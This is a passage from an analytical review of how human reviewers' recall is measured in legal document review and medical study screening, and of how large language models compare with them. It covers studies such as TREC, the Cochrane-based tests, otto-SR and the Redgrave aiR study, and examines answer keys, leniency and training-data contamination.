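Grossman and Cormack based their own measurements of human reviewers on data from the 2009 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual research event that NIST hosts. Teams searched 836,165 e-mails and attachments from the energy company Enron for documents that answered mock legal requests. To score the teams, law students or lawyers from document-review companies labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. The teams could appeal labels they disagreed with, and a senior attorney called the Topic Authority made the final decision.

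The labels after appeal were used to score both the teams and the reviewers whose first decisions the teams had challenged. The reviewers' recall averaged 59.3 percent across the five requests that Grossman and Cormack analysed, but it was not close to that average on any single request. Law students found 76 and 80 percent of the relevant documents on two requests about financial transactions. Professional reviewers found 79 percent on a request about football and gambling, 37 percent on one about destroying documents and 25 percent on one about financial forecasts.

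The article is also a likely source for the idea that people find about 70 percent. On three of the five requests, the reviewers and the technology-assisted teams all had recall between 67 and 80 percent. Grossman and Cormack describe these scores as "on the order of 70%" and judge them the best that anyone could reasonably achieve, given how much assessors disagree. The average recall they measured for human reviewers was more than ten points below 70 percent. The technology-assisted teams averaged 76.7 percent, and although the difference in recall was not statistically significant, their precision was clearly higher.

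It is harder to tell whether the reviewers were careless or disagreed with the Topic Authority. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents, from two requests, that the reviewers had rejected but a team and the Topic Authority had accepted. They classed 65 percent as plain mistakes, including an e-mail whose author planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., another 31 percent as misreadings of the guidelines, and only 4 percent as debatable. One of the misread documents was an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full. The Topic Authority counted it as relevant to a request about destroying documents because it included an instruction to delete messages. If the documents examined were typical of all the reviewers' misses on that request, treating every misread or debatable document as irrelevant would raise their recall only from 37 to about 49 percent.

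However, Grossman and Cormack did the classifying themselves, and Cormack had worked on one of the two systems compared. They also looked only at cases where the Topic Authority had sided with a team. The 211 documents exclude any debatable ones on which the Topic Authority agreed with the reviewers, so the method probably understates how often relevance was open to argument.

The article prompted William Webber, an information retrieval researcher, to write a workshop paper re-examining manual review, according to a post quoted in *How accurate can manual review be?* (Durusau, 2011). The e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) also covers the disagreement over causes. It contrasts Grossman and Cormack's emphasis on human error with a study by Webber, Praveen Chandar and Ben Carterette, which suggested that judgments of relevance are inherently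 fuzzy.

If carelessness caused most of the misses, better supervision would raise human recall, and a model that beat the TREC reviewers would have beaten a low baseline. If the misses came from real differences of opinion, even careful reviewers would fall well short of 100 percent against one attorney's labels, and so would a model unless it had learned that attorney's preferences. The plain mistakes show that carelessness played a part, but professional reviewers scored from 25 to 79 percent depending on the request, which suggests that the subject mattered too.

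### The argument over people and predictive coding

Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, objected to how lawyers and courts had used the TREC results. Both technology-assisted teams had relied heavily on people, and a person had read every document that Cormack's University of Waterloo team submitted. The results therefore could not show that software alone does better than attorneys, or that having attorneys check what the software selects is pointless.

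Keeling and colleagues also presented data from a real legal matter in which software scored the documents and lawyers reviewed those above a cutoff. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that the analysis contained a "material error". They did not go through the objections to their TREC study, but said later research had confirmed its findings and shown that human screening after such software raises precision at the expense of recall. *Humans Against the Machines*, a follow-up by Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), acknowledged a mistake in their figures. Human review had raised precision by 8.1 percentage points, not 15.8, and lowered recall by 3.4 points, not 2.7. The corrected figures are consistent with the trade-off Grossman and Cormack described, though Keeling and colleagues still considered it a good one.

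The follow-up's figure of 71.6 percent for the lawyers' recall is mostly a consequence of the software's cutoff, although it looks like another measurement of about 70 percent. Subject experts, who could not see the lawyers' decisions, found 1,247 relevant documents in a sample of those the lawyers had read. The lawyers had marked 1,190 of them, or 95 percent, as relevant. Keeling and colleagues multiplied that 95 percent by 75 percent, the recall they assumed for the cutoff. Most of the relevant documents counted as missing were therefore ones the lawyers had never seen.

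Estimated recall for the whole production, meaning everything handed to the other side, was 92.7 percent. This figure is higher partly because the company also had to hand over documents below the cutoff if they belonged with one above it, such as an attachment to a selected e-mail. Human recall in this project can therefore be reported as 95, 72 or 93 percent, depending on whether the figure covers the lawyers' reading, the reading combined with the cutoff, or the complete production.

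### Medical screening by one reader or two

Medical researchers usually screen studies in two stages, first reading titles and abstracts and then the full text of whatever remains. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, in *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, tested the first stage with 280 volunteers from 60 countries. They randomly assigned each volunteer 100 abstracts from a published review of either a drug treatment or a public health topic. The volunteers completed a training exercise and made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, so about 12 people screened each one.

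*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020), the journal article on the trial, used the two published reviews as the answer key. A single reader had a recall of 86.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 80.6 to 91.2), and two readers together had 97.5 percent. Adding the second reader also increased false alarms, lowering specificity from 79.2 to 68.7 percent. If readers missed studies independently and either could keep an abstract, a pair would find about 98.2 percent, so the volunteers' misses overlapped only a little. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to topics, and calculated the results for single readers and pairs from the same decisions.

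Other studies of single screening report smaller losses on average, but the range is wide. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* used a large collection of reviews to calculate that a single reader would have missed 9 percent of eligible studies, though the loss varied considerably with the reasons for excluding studies. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review that found a median loss of 5 percent and a range of 0 to 58 percent. The top of that range matches a case in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, where one less experienced reader missed 11 of 19 studies.

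Recall can fall much further by the end of full-text screening. In *Prompting is all you need*, Cao, Sang and colleagues (2024) recruited four researchers with systematic review experience and gave them a calibration exercise. The researchers then rescreened material from five published reviews. At least two people judged each item, and they settled disagreements through discussion or a third person. Their average recall was 90.9 percent after abstract screening but only 75.1 percent after full-text screening, with individual reviews ranging from 44.1 to 100 percent at that final stage.

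Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that screening by two people is prone to error, especially at the full-text stage. It may also reflect a difference in interpretation. The answer key was the decisions of the original authors, who had written the eligibility criteria and could have applied unwritten rules that the four researchers did not know. The average is close to the 72 to 77.5 percent that three researchers scored in a test described in the next section, but the results span 56 points, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular review.

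### What raises or lowers human recall

In Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, adding a second reader cut the share of missed studies from about 13 to 3 percent. But Cao and colleagues' results show that two readers don't guarantee high recall. The benefit depends on whether the readers miss different documents and on how they settle disagreements. If both must agree to keep a document, a second reader can lower recall but not raise it.

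The stage of screening matters partly because losses add up. Cao and colleagues' reviewers lost about 9 percent of the eligible studies at the abstract stage and another 16 percent at the full-text stage. Reviewers also make different decisions at each stage. They can keep an abstract because the study might be eligible, but they have to make a final decision on each criterion when they read the full text. Recall from abstract screening therefore shouldn't serve as a baseline for a model that makes final decisions, nor should recall from full-text screening serve as one for a model that screens abstracts.

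Experienced reviewers seem to miss less, but job titles are a weak guide to recall. *Paper 2*, a guide to performing rapid reviews, cites a study in which experienced single screeners missed 3 percent of eligible studies and less experienced ones missed 6 percent. At TREC, the law students had higher recall on their two requests than the professional reviewers had on two of their three. This shows that "professional reviewers" is too vague a description of a baseline, but not that students are better reviewers, since the groups worked on different requests.

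Time and fatigue plausibly affect reviewers' judgments, but none of these studies isolated their effects. Roitblat and colleagues thought the long hours had almost certainly made the 225 attorneys tired and inattentive, but they had no rested team for comparison. Volunteers labelling documents for TREC in 2008 averaged about 21.5 an hour, and the track's organisers did not test whether a slower pace would have changed their answers.

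Low prevalence may worsen the effect of fatigue. Grossman and Cormack cite experiments on visual search in which people overlooked targets more often when targets were rare. The TREC reviewers worked on samples with a higher proportion of relevant documents than the full collection, so their recall might have been lower if they had read everything. A baseline from such a sample could therefore overstate what people would find in ordinary work.

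The choice of reference standard can affect measured recall more than any of these. Changing it moved Team B's recall by 36 points, although the team's decisions stayed the same. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* used the combined results of three single screeners as its reference standard. This avoided the need for a separate panel, but a study that all three overlooked could not count as a miss.

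### What a 70 percent figure can mean

Several figures in these studies fall between 65 and 84 percent. They measure different things, but each could be cited to support the claim that "humans find about 70 percent".

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 77% and 84% | Recall of two teams against partly adjudicated labels | Grossman and Cormack, from Roitblat and colleagues' data |
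| 75% | Average recall of experienced reviewers against published reviews' decisions | Cao and colleagues |
| 65% | Recall, at equal precision, that Voorhees took as the level of human agreement | Voorhees, quoted by Grossman and Cormack |
| 70% | Share of all documents that two teams labelled alike | Roitblat and colleagues |
| 72% | Lawyers' recall multiplied by the assumed recall of a software cutoff | Keeling and colleagues |
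| 75% | Minimum recall required by a legal review protocol | Keeling and colleagues |

Percent agreement is the easiest of these to mistake for recall. It counts every document on which two reviewers give the same label, including the irrelevant ones, which usually make up most of the collection. A reviewer who flagged nothing in Roitblat and colleagues' sample would have agreed with the original attorneys on 90 percent of the documents, with zero recall. Team A agreed with the attorneys more often than Team B did but found fewer of the documents the attorneys had marked as relevant.

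Chance also explains much of the agreement between the two teams. They agreed on 70 percent of the documents, but would have agreed on about 61 percent by chance, given how many each flagged. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the reviewers achieved, was 0.24.

Agreement can be well above recall even when relevant and irrelevant documents are equally common. In a check at TREC in 2008, new assessors relabelled ten relevant and ten irrelevant documents for each of several repeated topics. They agreed with the earlier assessors on 71.3 percent of the documents, but marked only 58 percent of the previously relevant ones as relevant. Using the agreement figure as a human recall baseline would have set the baseline about 13 points too high.

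Overlap between two reviewers differs from recall. It usually means the number of documents both flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged. For Roitblat and colleagues' two teams, it was 28 percent. If two reviewers have 65 percent recall and 65 percent precision when measured against each other, their overlap is only 48 percent. Comparing a model's recall with human overlap would therefore make the model look better than comparing it with human recall.

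A recall target doesn't show how much human reviewers actually find. The protocol in Keeling and colleagues' project required the lawyers to find at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, and the final production contained an estimated 92.7 percent. A model that found 80 percent would have met the requirement but found less than the process it was meant to replace. Blair and Maron's searchers also had a target of 75 percent, but they found only 20 percent.

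### A human baseline borrowed from another test

Even a properly measured human recall figure can mislead when it is compared with a model's recall on different documents. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, published in April 2026, reports that its models' average recall on abstracts was 86.6 percent and concludes that the models matched human recall. The human figure, also 86.6 percent, comes from Gartlehner and colleagues' trial and was not measured on the abstracts that the models screened.

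The volunteers had screened 2,000 abstracts from two reviews, one on a drug treatment and one on a public health topic. The models screened 702 records from four other reviews, on depression, diabetes, breathing support for premature babies and orthodontics, which had included 61 studies in total. Both sets of answer keys came from published reviews, but the reviews may have differed in how clearly their criteria separated eligible studies from the rest, so human recall on the four reviews could have been above or below 86.6 percent. Recall for Cao and colleagues' pairs ranged from 84.1 to 100 percent across reviews at the abstract stage alone.

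The model figure is also an unusual average, because it covers three models and 515 prompts on each of the four reviews, and many of the prompts left out the eligibility criteria. One contained only the sentence "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and instructions on the format of the answer. With that prompt, the models kept nearly everything when screening titles and abstracts, so their recall was 98.8 percent and their specificity was 8.7 percent. The volunteers all had the criteria and had practised using them. When the prompts included the criteria, the models' average recall across titles and abstracts was 79.9 percent.

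The match also disappears when specificity is considered. On abstracts, the models kept 69 percent of the irrelevant records, while the volunteers kept 21 percent of theirs, and the study reports that human specificity was higher. Differences between the reviews probably don't fully explain this gap, so the evidence favours the human readers overall, although only a test on the same abstracts could show by how much.

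*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites the same trial for an estimated 13 percent risk that a single reviewer wrongly excludes a relevant study, and suggests that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer. The estimate is a reasonable argument for adding a second reviewer, since other studies also found that single reviewers miss eligible studies. It would be less suitable as a pass mark for the AI, because the share missed in those studies ranged from none to more than half.

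Elicit, which sells screening software, compares its tool's 97 percent recall and 93 percent specificity on abstracts with 98 and 69 percent for pairs of human reviewers. The human figures probably come from the trial, whose 97.5 and 68.7 percent round to the same numbers. If so, the tool and the trial's volunteers screened different sets of abstracts, and that difference could explain part of the tool's 24-point lead in specificity.

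## Tests that reuse published reviews as the answer key

Researchers can give people and a model the same documents instead of borrowing a human baseline. A published systematic review is a convenient source of documents because it includes the search terms, the eligibility criteria and a list of the included studies. Anyone can repeat the search, ask a model and new readers to screen the results, and count how many of the included studies each of them keeps. The list serves as the reference standard, so nobody has to label the documents to create one.

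### Twenty-three Cochrane reviews

In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025), Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues used all 23 reviews from the August 2023 issue of the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a collection of medical reviews known for its strict methods. They reran each review's search and dropped records that were newer than the original search or had no abstract. The reviews had included 271 of the remaining 119,695 records.

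They compared prompts on a smaller development set of 800 records, made up of the 271 included studies and 23 randomly chosen excluded records from each review. Six models screened this set with six prompts. One prompt showed only the title, and the other five ranged from neutral to an "extreme" bias towards inclusion. Three human researchers, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, screened the same 800 records. The table shows their results and those of four models, each with the prompt the researchers judged best for it. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

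| | Relevant records kept (of 271) | Irrelevant records kept (of 529) | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 202 | 20 | 74.5% | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| Bravo | 195 | 19 | 72.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Charlie | 210 | 24 | 77.5% | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 271 | 321 | 100% | 39.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 13 | 60.5% | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o | 247 | 55 | 91.1% | 89.6% | 81.8% |
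| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 222 | 18 | 81.9% | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| Keep everything | 271 | 529 | 100% | 0% | 33.9% |

According to the article's abstract, the models beat the human researchers on recall, precision and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity. But a different model had the best score on each measure. GPT-4 had the highest precision but lower recall than any of the researchers. GPT-3.5 achieved perfect recall by keeping 592 of the 800 records. Keeping every record would have given the same recall, with a precision of 34 percent instead of 46 percent.

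GPT-3.5 did better than chance, since keeping 592 records at random would have found only about 74 percent of the relevant ones. The three people also found roughly 74 percent, but they each kept only 19 to 24 irrelevant records, while GPT-3.5 kept 321. Its higher recall therefore doesn't show that it was better at recognising eligible studies.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results support a sounder claim. It found 12 to 27 more relevant records than the individual human readers and kept fewer irrelevant ones than any of them did, so a looser threshold for inclusion doesn't explain its lead. Some of the lead may still be luck, because its margin over Charlie was only 12 records and the researchers chose its prompt based on its results on these same 800 records.

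All six models date from 2024 and have long been superseded, so the results are more useful for showing how such a test works than for judging what current models can do.

### From one record in three to one in 442

About a third of the records in the development set were relevant, compared with one in 442 (0.23 percent) in the full search results. Sanghera and colleagues ran five of the models on the full set, and GPT-3.5 again found every included study. But it also kept about 69,400 irrelevant records, which lowered its precision to 0.4 percent. Someone checking its selections would have read 257 records for each eligible study, compared with about two on the development set.

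Claude kept about 2,100 irrelevant records on the full set, with a precision of 9.6 percent, so a person would have to read about ten of the records it kept to find each eligible study. Neither model had become worse at the task. Claude's recall was almost the same as before and its specificity was slightly higher, but the full set had over 200 times as many irrelevant records.

GPT-3.5's selections could still have saved some work. It set aside about 50,000 records without losing any of the 271 included studies, whereas discarding the same number at random would have lost about 113. That is a good reason to use such a model as a first filter, though it doesn't make it a better screener than a person.

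Sanghera and colleagues say that the models maintained high recall on the full set, but that set contained the same 271 relevant records as before and added only irrelevant ones. The result is therefore weaker confirmation than it sounds. Claude's recall moved from 81.9 to 82.3 percent, a change that a repeat run might produce. Testing whether the chosen prompts work elsewhere would have required relevant studies from other reviews.

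The models' specificity was 2 to 10 percentage points higher on the full set than on the development set, possibly because the mix of reviews differed. Each review supplied 23 excluded records to the development set, but in the full set one review supplied 20,319 records and another only 189. No human readers screened the full set, so nobody knows whether their specificity would have been higher too.

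The researchers also combined screeners in pairs, some of which kept a record if either member selected it. On the development set, 66 such pairs had perfect recall. The most precise of them all included GPT-3.5 and had the same precision as GPT-3.5 alone, 45.8 percent, because GPT-3.5 had already found every included study. Pairing GPT-4o with Claude was more useful. On the full set, the pair found 93.7 percent of the included studies with a specificity of 94.5 percent, compared with 90.4 percent and 94.9 percent for GPT-4o alone.

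### What counts as a miss

The results also include the original Cochrane authors, whose recall is 100 percent because their own list was the answer key. Sanghera and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the three fresh readers a more useful comparison.

The fresh readers had a harder task than the original authors, who settled their list after reading full texts and knew what they had meant by their criteria. Suppose a review accepts only randomised trials and one trial's abstract doesn't mention random assignment. A reader could reasonably exclude that trial, but this would count as a miss because the trial is on the review's inclusion list. Screeners usually keep doubtful records to avoid such misses. The models saw the same abstracts, but the researchers had tested them at several levels of leniency and picked the one that worked best. Some of GPT-4o's lead over the people may therefore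 come from a better-chosen level of leniency.

Measured recall also depends on which of a review's lists the researchers use as the answer key. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, scored models against two lists from the same psychiatry review. GPT-5 kept 57 percent of the 191 abstracts that the human screeners sent on for full-text reading, but 90 percent of the 63 studies that the review finally included. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a regularly updated review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. GPT-4o kept every study that the reviewers finally included, but when the key was the human decisions on abstracts, its recall ranged from 58 to 100 percent across updates.

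The list of records that passed abstract screening includes borderline ones that people kept to be safe and rejected later. A model that drops those records early has lower recall against this list without harming the review. The final list of included studies is therefore usually the better answer key, but it omits any eligible study that the original screeners rejected from its abstract. If a new screener correctly keeps such a study, the test counts it as a false positive.

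### The otto-SR screening test

The strongest result of this kind comes from otto-SR, a system that screens studies and extracts their data. Its developers, who include several members of Cao's team, tested it on 32,357 citations from five reviews in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Its recall was 96.7 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for graduate-level human researchers. Specificity was similar, at 97.9 percent for otto-SR and 98.1 percent for the researchers. Cao describes the human screening as "traditional dual human workflows" in a 2026 conference abstract with the same title, so the baseline is the work of two screeners rather than one.

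The comparison avoids the main problem with GPT-3.5's perfect score. A 0.2-point difference in specificity is about 65 records in the whole collection, far too few to explain a 15-point lead in recall. The system also had the kind of evidence that the original authors used. According to otto-SR's project summary page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screened both the abstracts and the full texts.

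The answer key for the screening test is less convincing, because it consisted of the original authors' unadjudicated decisions after full-text screening. For the data extraction and risk-of-bias tests, the developers had the original answers adjudicated by blinded reviewers. The 18 percent of studies that the human researchers missed may therefore include some on which they read the criteria differently from the original authors, and perhaps some that the original authors wrongly included. Inclusion lists can also be incomplete. In a later phase of the study, otto-SR found nearly twice as many eligible studies for a set of Cochrane reviews as their authors had.

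Independent errors in the answer key would shrink otto-SR's lead rather than create it, so an imperfect key doesn't by itself undermine the result. The result is in doubt only if something that didn't affect the human researchers pushed otto-SR towards the original reviewers' decisions, such as training on the published reviews.

Cao's abstract calls the system's performance "superhuman". The screening test supports the claim that otto-SR reproduced the published decisions in these five reviews better than the human researchers did. It can't show that otto-SR screens better than the people who wrote the reviews, because their decisions are the answer key and nothing can score above it. Five reviews are also a small sample, given how widely human recall varied between reviews in the same group's earlier study.

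### How prompts change the result

That earlier study also shows how much a model's recall can depend on its prompt. Cao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to screen abstracts for ten reviews, and it found an average of 53.4 percent of the relevant studies with a simple prompt and 97.0 percent with a revised one. Against a human baseline of 70 percent, the model's recall would have been much worse with the simple prompt and much better with the revised one.

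In the revised prompt, the researchers told the model to work through the eligibility criteria one at a time. They also gave the aims of the review, warned that abstracts leave out details and stressed the importance of keeping relevant studies. Some of these changes probably improved the model's reasoning, while others made it more lenient. On the records the researchers used to develop the prompt, recall rose from 30 to 94.5 percent and specificity fell from 100 to 94 percent. The change is well worth making if half of the records are relevant, but if only 1 percent are, it would add about nine false alarms for every extra relevant study found.

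Godhwani and Benrimoh also tested a second review, with 7,741 abstracts and 71 included studies, where raising recall added far more false alarms than in the first. They reorganised the criteria and biased the prompt towards inclusion, which raised the recall of xAI's Grok 4 Fast from 44 to 85 percent. Its false alarms rose from 159 to 1,896, or about 60 more for each additional study it found. GPT-5 mini had reached 80 percent recall with the original criteria and only 642 false alarms.

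Leniency can produce the same pattern outside medicine. *Analysis of Automated Document Relevance Annotation for Information Retrieval* (Correia, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini with an expert at judging whether oil and gas drilling reports were relevant to a set of queries, using another expert's labels as the answer key. The model had 98.3 percent recall and 40.7 percent precision, while the expert had 73.0 percent recall and 86.7 percent precision. For every 100 relevant reports, the model found about 98 and wrongly flagged about 143 others, while the expert found 73 and wrongly flagged about 11.

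A small classifier trained on the first expert's labels found 86 with 14 false alarms. It came much closer to beating the second expert on the same terms than GPT-4o mini did, but the answer key also came from the first expert.

A model can also be too strict. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a recall of 72 percent and a precision of 79 percent when it screened abstracts on seven pathogens. Its recall was far lower than GPT-4o mini's on the drilling reports, partly because it was stricter about which abstracts it accepted, though the tasks also differed.

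Readers can check for these trade-offs only if researchers publish enough of their results. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examined 29 papers on screening with language models. Only seven gave the counts for all four cells of the confusion matrix, and another four gave enough information to work them out.

The choice of measure can favour a poor screener. On one software engineering review with 9,695 articles, the model with the highest accuracy (the share of all records classified correctly) missed 63.3 percent of the relevant articles. When missed studies were weighted ten times as heavily as false alarms, the best-scoring model missed 5.8 percent.

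### Why one average hides so much

The choice of review can matter as much as the choice of model. Godhwani and Benrimoh ran the same models on their two psychiatry reviews, applying each review's original criteria and using its final list of included studies as the answer key.

| Model | Recall, review of 821 abstracts | Recall, review of 7,741 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 80% |
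| Grok 4 Fast | 92% | 44% |
| Gemini Flash | 98% | 21% |

Every model in the table would beat a 70 percent human baseline on the smaller review, but only GPT-5 mini would beat it on the larger one. The smaller review already had its criteria arranged by population, intervention and outcome, which may have helped the models. The larger review required judgments about how each study defined the early symptoms of psychosis.

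Newer models haven't removed this variation. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared eight newer models with seven older ones on software engineering reviews. The average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match with the key, rose only from 0.347 to 0.365. The differences between reviews were still larger than those between models. Clarifying the eligibility criteria raised recall slightly.

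Some of the variation may come from the answer keys. Madeyski and colleagues point out that two of the 24 reviews in the collection that Huotala and colleagues built on contain no excluded papers. A rule that kept every paper would therefore be perfect on both. Other reviews are hard to screen. Sanghera and colleagues found that reviews on which people had low recall tended to be difficult for the models too, although this explained only about a fifth of the variation in recall.

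Results can be much steadier within one subject. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on five sets of records from reviews about sepsis. The model missed four relevant studies among 16,645 records, and its recall was between 94 and 100 percent on every set. Its precision was only 2 to 15 percent, mostly because no more than 2 percent of the records were relevant, but it cut the reading by 49 to 88 percent.

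An average across mixed subjects can make a model look more reliable than it is. In *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026) report that a small Llama model's average recall across six sets of records matched a human recall of 86 percent, a figure taken from earlier literature. The model's results varied greatly between sets, so someone planning a new review would need to know which set their own records most resembled.

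### Whether the models had seen the answers

A published review's inclusion list may be in a model's training data. If the model has memorized that a review included a particular trial, it can keep the trial without assessing the abstract. It would also repeat the review's mistakes. Its measured recall would be too high, and the advantage would disappear on a new review.

Sanghera and colleagues used reviews from August 2023, and GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, according to *ACL-rlg* (2025). The training data could therefore have included the finished reviews. Sanghera and colleagues discuss three limitations of their study, but training exposure isn't one of them. The abstract of the otto-SR study doesn't mention it either.

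Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *ACL-rlg* tested how well GPT-4o could reproduce reading lists from published tutorials on language technology. GPT-4o scored lower on lists from 2023 onwards, but ordinary search engines did not, which strongly suggests that GPT-4o had memorized some of the older lists. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) describes a test of how accurately models extracted facts from 60 news and media documents, 27 of them published after the models' training data ended. The models were no less accurate on the newer documents, but those documents were also more uniform and easier to process, which could have hidden an effect of memorization.

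Unpublished reviews give more direct evidence, because their inclusion lists can't have been in the training data. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* used five reviews, at least two of which were still in progress. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had at least 90 percent recall on every review when screening titles and abstracts. Godhwani and Benrimoh tested models on one published and one unpublished review, and the models did better on the unpublished one. Models therefore don't need to remember inclusion lists to reach high recall, though remembering them could still have added several points to the scores on published reviews.

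The safest approach is to have the models screen before anyone has decided which studies are eligible. Figalová and colleagues did this in their review of research on gaze. They registered their plan in February 2026, and the people and models finished screening the abstracts in March, before the review lead assessed the full texts. Figalová and colleagues say they had no way to tell whether the models had seen individual articles in training, but the models couldn't have seen the eligibility decisions.

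GPT-5.4 only matched the people in that test, at about 83 percent recall. Its recall was 67 percent when it received all the records at once instead of in smaller files. Keeping every record selected by either the review lead or the student team would have retained 98.1 percent of the eligible studies. Replacing the students with GPT-5.4 would have retained 97.2 percent, with almost the same amount of reading.

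These results are much less favourable to models than otto-SR's 15-point lead, but training exposure is only one possible reason for the difference. Figalová and colleagues used ordinary chat interfaces, gave the models only titles and abstracts, and studied a single review with unusually vague criteria. The otto-SR system was built for the task and also read full texts. Testing it alongside human screeners on reviews still in progress would show how much of its lead remains when no published list could have been in its training data.

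## A legal head-to-head judged by a blind expert

The screening tests took their correct answers from published reviews, which might have been in a model's training data. For the Redgrave study, which reported 88 percent recall for aiR and 64 percent for the older process, an expert labelled a new sample of documents without seeing aiR's answers. The documents came from a public archive, so the model behind aiR may have been trained on some of them, but not on the expert's labels, which didn't exist yet.

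### Two reviews of one archive

The collection held 45,004 documents from the archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. Robert Keeling, one of the study's authors, explains in his summary *Results Are In* that a document was relevant only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard of federal requirements on drug marketing and controlled substances. Mentioning opioids or sales wasn't enough.

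aiR worked from written instructions, much like those a law firm gives its reviewers. It applied them to each document and returned a grade, its reasons and the passages that supported them. This took about 18 hours of attorney time.

Redgrave's human comparison team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours over seven business days reviewing documents with active learning. In this method, reviewers label some documents, and software uses those labels to rank the unread ones by likely relevance. The reviewers read the highest-ranked documents next, and each new decision updates the ranking. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that a team usually stops when relevant documents become rare and leaves the rest unread.

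The review company Cimplifi supplied the team and worked under Redgrave's supervision. According to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), the reviewers didn't know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to work differently from usual. The expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant.

Relativity sells both aiR and the active-learning software. It distributes the study through a marketing page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, where it promises a 98 percent reduction in review hours and calls the study independent. Keeling's summary also appeared on Relativity's blog. These ties are a reason to check the figures closely, though some of the study's choices went against aiR. Neil Cameron, the study's most detailed critic apart from Cormack and Grossman, notes in *Gen AI TAR* (2026) that the researchers counted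 close calls against the tool.

### From percentages to documents

The published percentages and the total of 73 relevant documents are enough to reconstruct the results. The counts of relevant documents found are exact, but the counts of false alarms could be off by a few because the published precision is rounded.

| In the sample of 1,000 | aiR | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, flagged | 64 | 47 |
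| Relevant, set aside | 9 | 26 |
| Irrelevant, flagged | about 157 | about 73 |
| Irrelevant, set aside | about 770 | about 854 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 88% (78 to 93) | 64% (53 to 74) |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |

The intervals account for chance in which documents were sampled. aiR's interval is entirely above the 70 percent that people often quote as human recall, while the team's includes it. The gap between aiR and the team is also unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the team had found all nine relevant documents that aiR missed, aiR would have found 26 that the team missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 would occur about six times in a thousand. The intervals don't account for mistakes in the expert's labels, or for how well a different 24 people might have done.

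aiR flagged about 100 more documents than the team and found 17 more relevant ones, a gain of one for every six extra flags. Among the documents the team had set aside, only about one in 34 was relevant, so flagging another 100 of those at random would have added about three. Indiscriminate flagging therefore explains little of aiR's lead. A more lenient team might still have closed some of the gap, because lawyers told to keep every doubtful document would have chosen their extra 100 with some skill.

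The study's write-up on Law.com was titled *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*, where TAR stands for technology-assisted review. Cameron thinks "better at TAR" would be accurate, because the study compared aiR with one traditional set-up on one yes/no task. "Nearly expert" is also generous. At the setting that gave 88 percent recall, aiR and the expert agreed on only 28 percent of the documents that at least one of them had flagged. For the team and the expert, the figure was about 32 percent. aiR missed fewer of the expert's relevant documents, but the team's selections were slightly closer to the expert's overall.

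The saving in hours also depends on whether lawyers check aiR's selections. In the whole archive, aiR would have flagged about 9,900 documents, roughly seven in ten of them irrelevant. By Cormack and Grossman's count, the older software had passed 34,409 documents to the lawyers, who therefore read about 31 an hour. At that pace, checking aiR's selections would take about 325 hours, reducing the total saving from 98 percent to about 70 percent. The lawyers would probably also reject some of the relevant documents, which would lower aiR's recall.

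### How the team's own check reported 100 percent

At the end of its review, the human team ran a standard quality check that put the team's recall at 100 percent, but the expert's sample put it at 64 percent.

An active-learning review rejects documents in two ways. Lawyers read some and mark them irrelevant, while the software ranks others so low that nobody reads them. The usual check samples only the unread documents, which Ahmadia and colleagues describe as the main concern in this kind of review. To estimate recall, the team then does the following:

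1. Count the documents that the lawyers marked as relevant.
2. Use the sample to estimate how many relevant documents remain unread.
3. Divide the first number by the sum of the two.

If the sample contains no relevant documents, the estimate is 100 percent, however many relevant documents the lawyers read and rejected.

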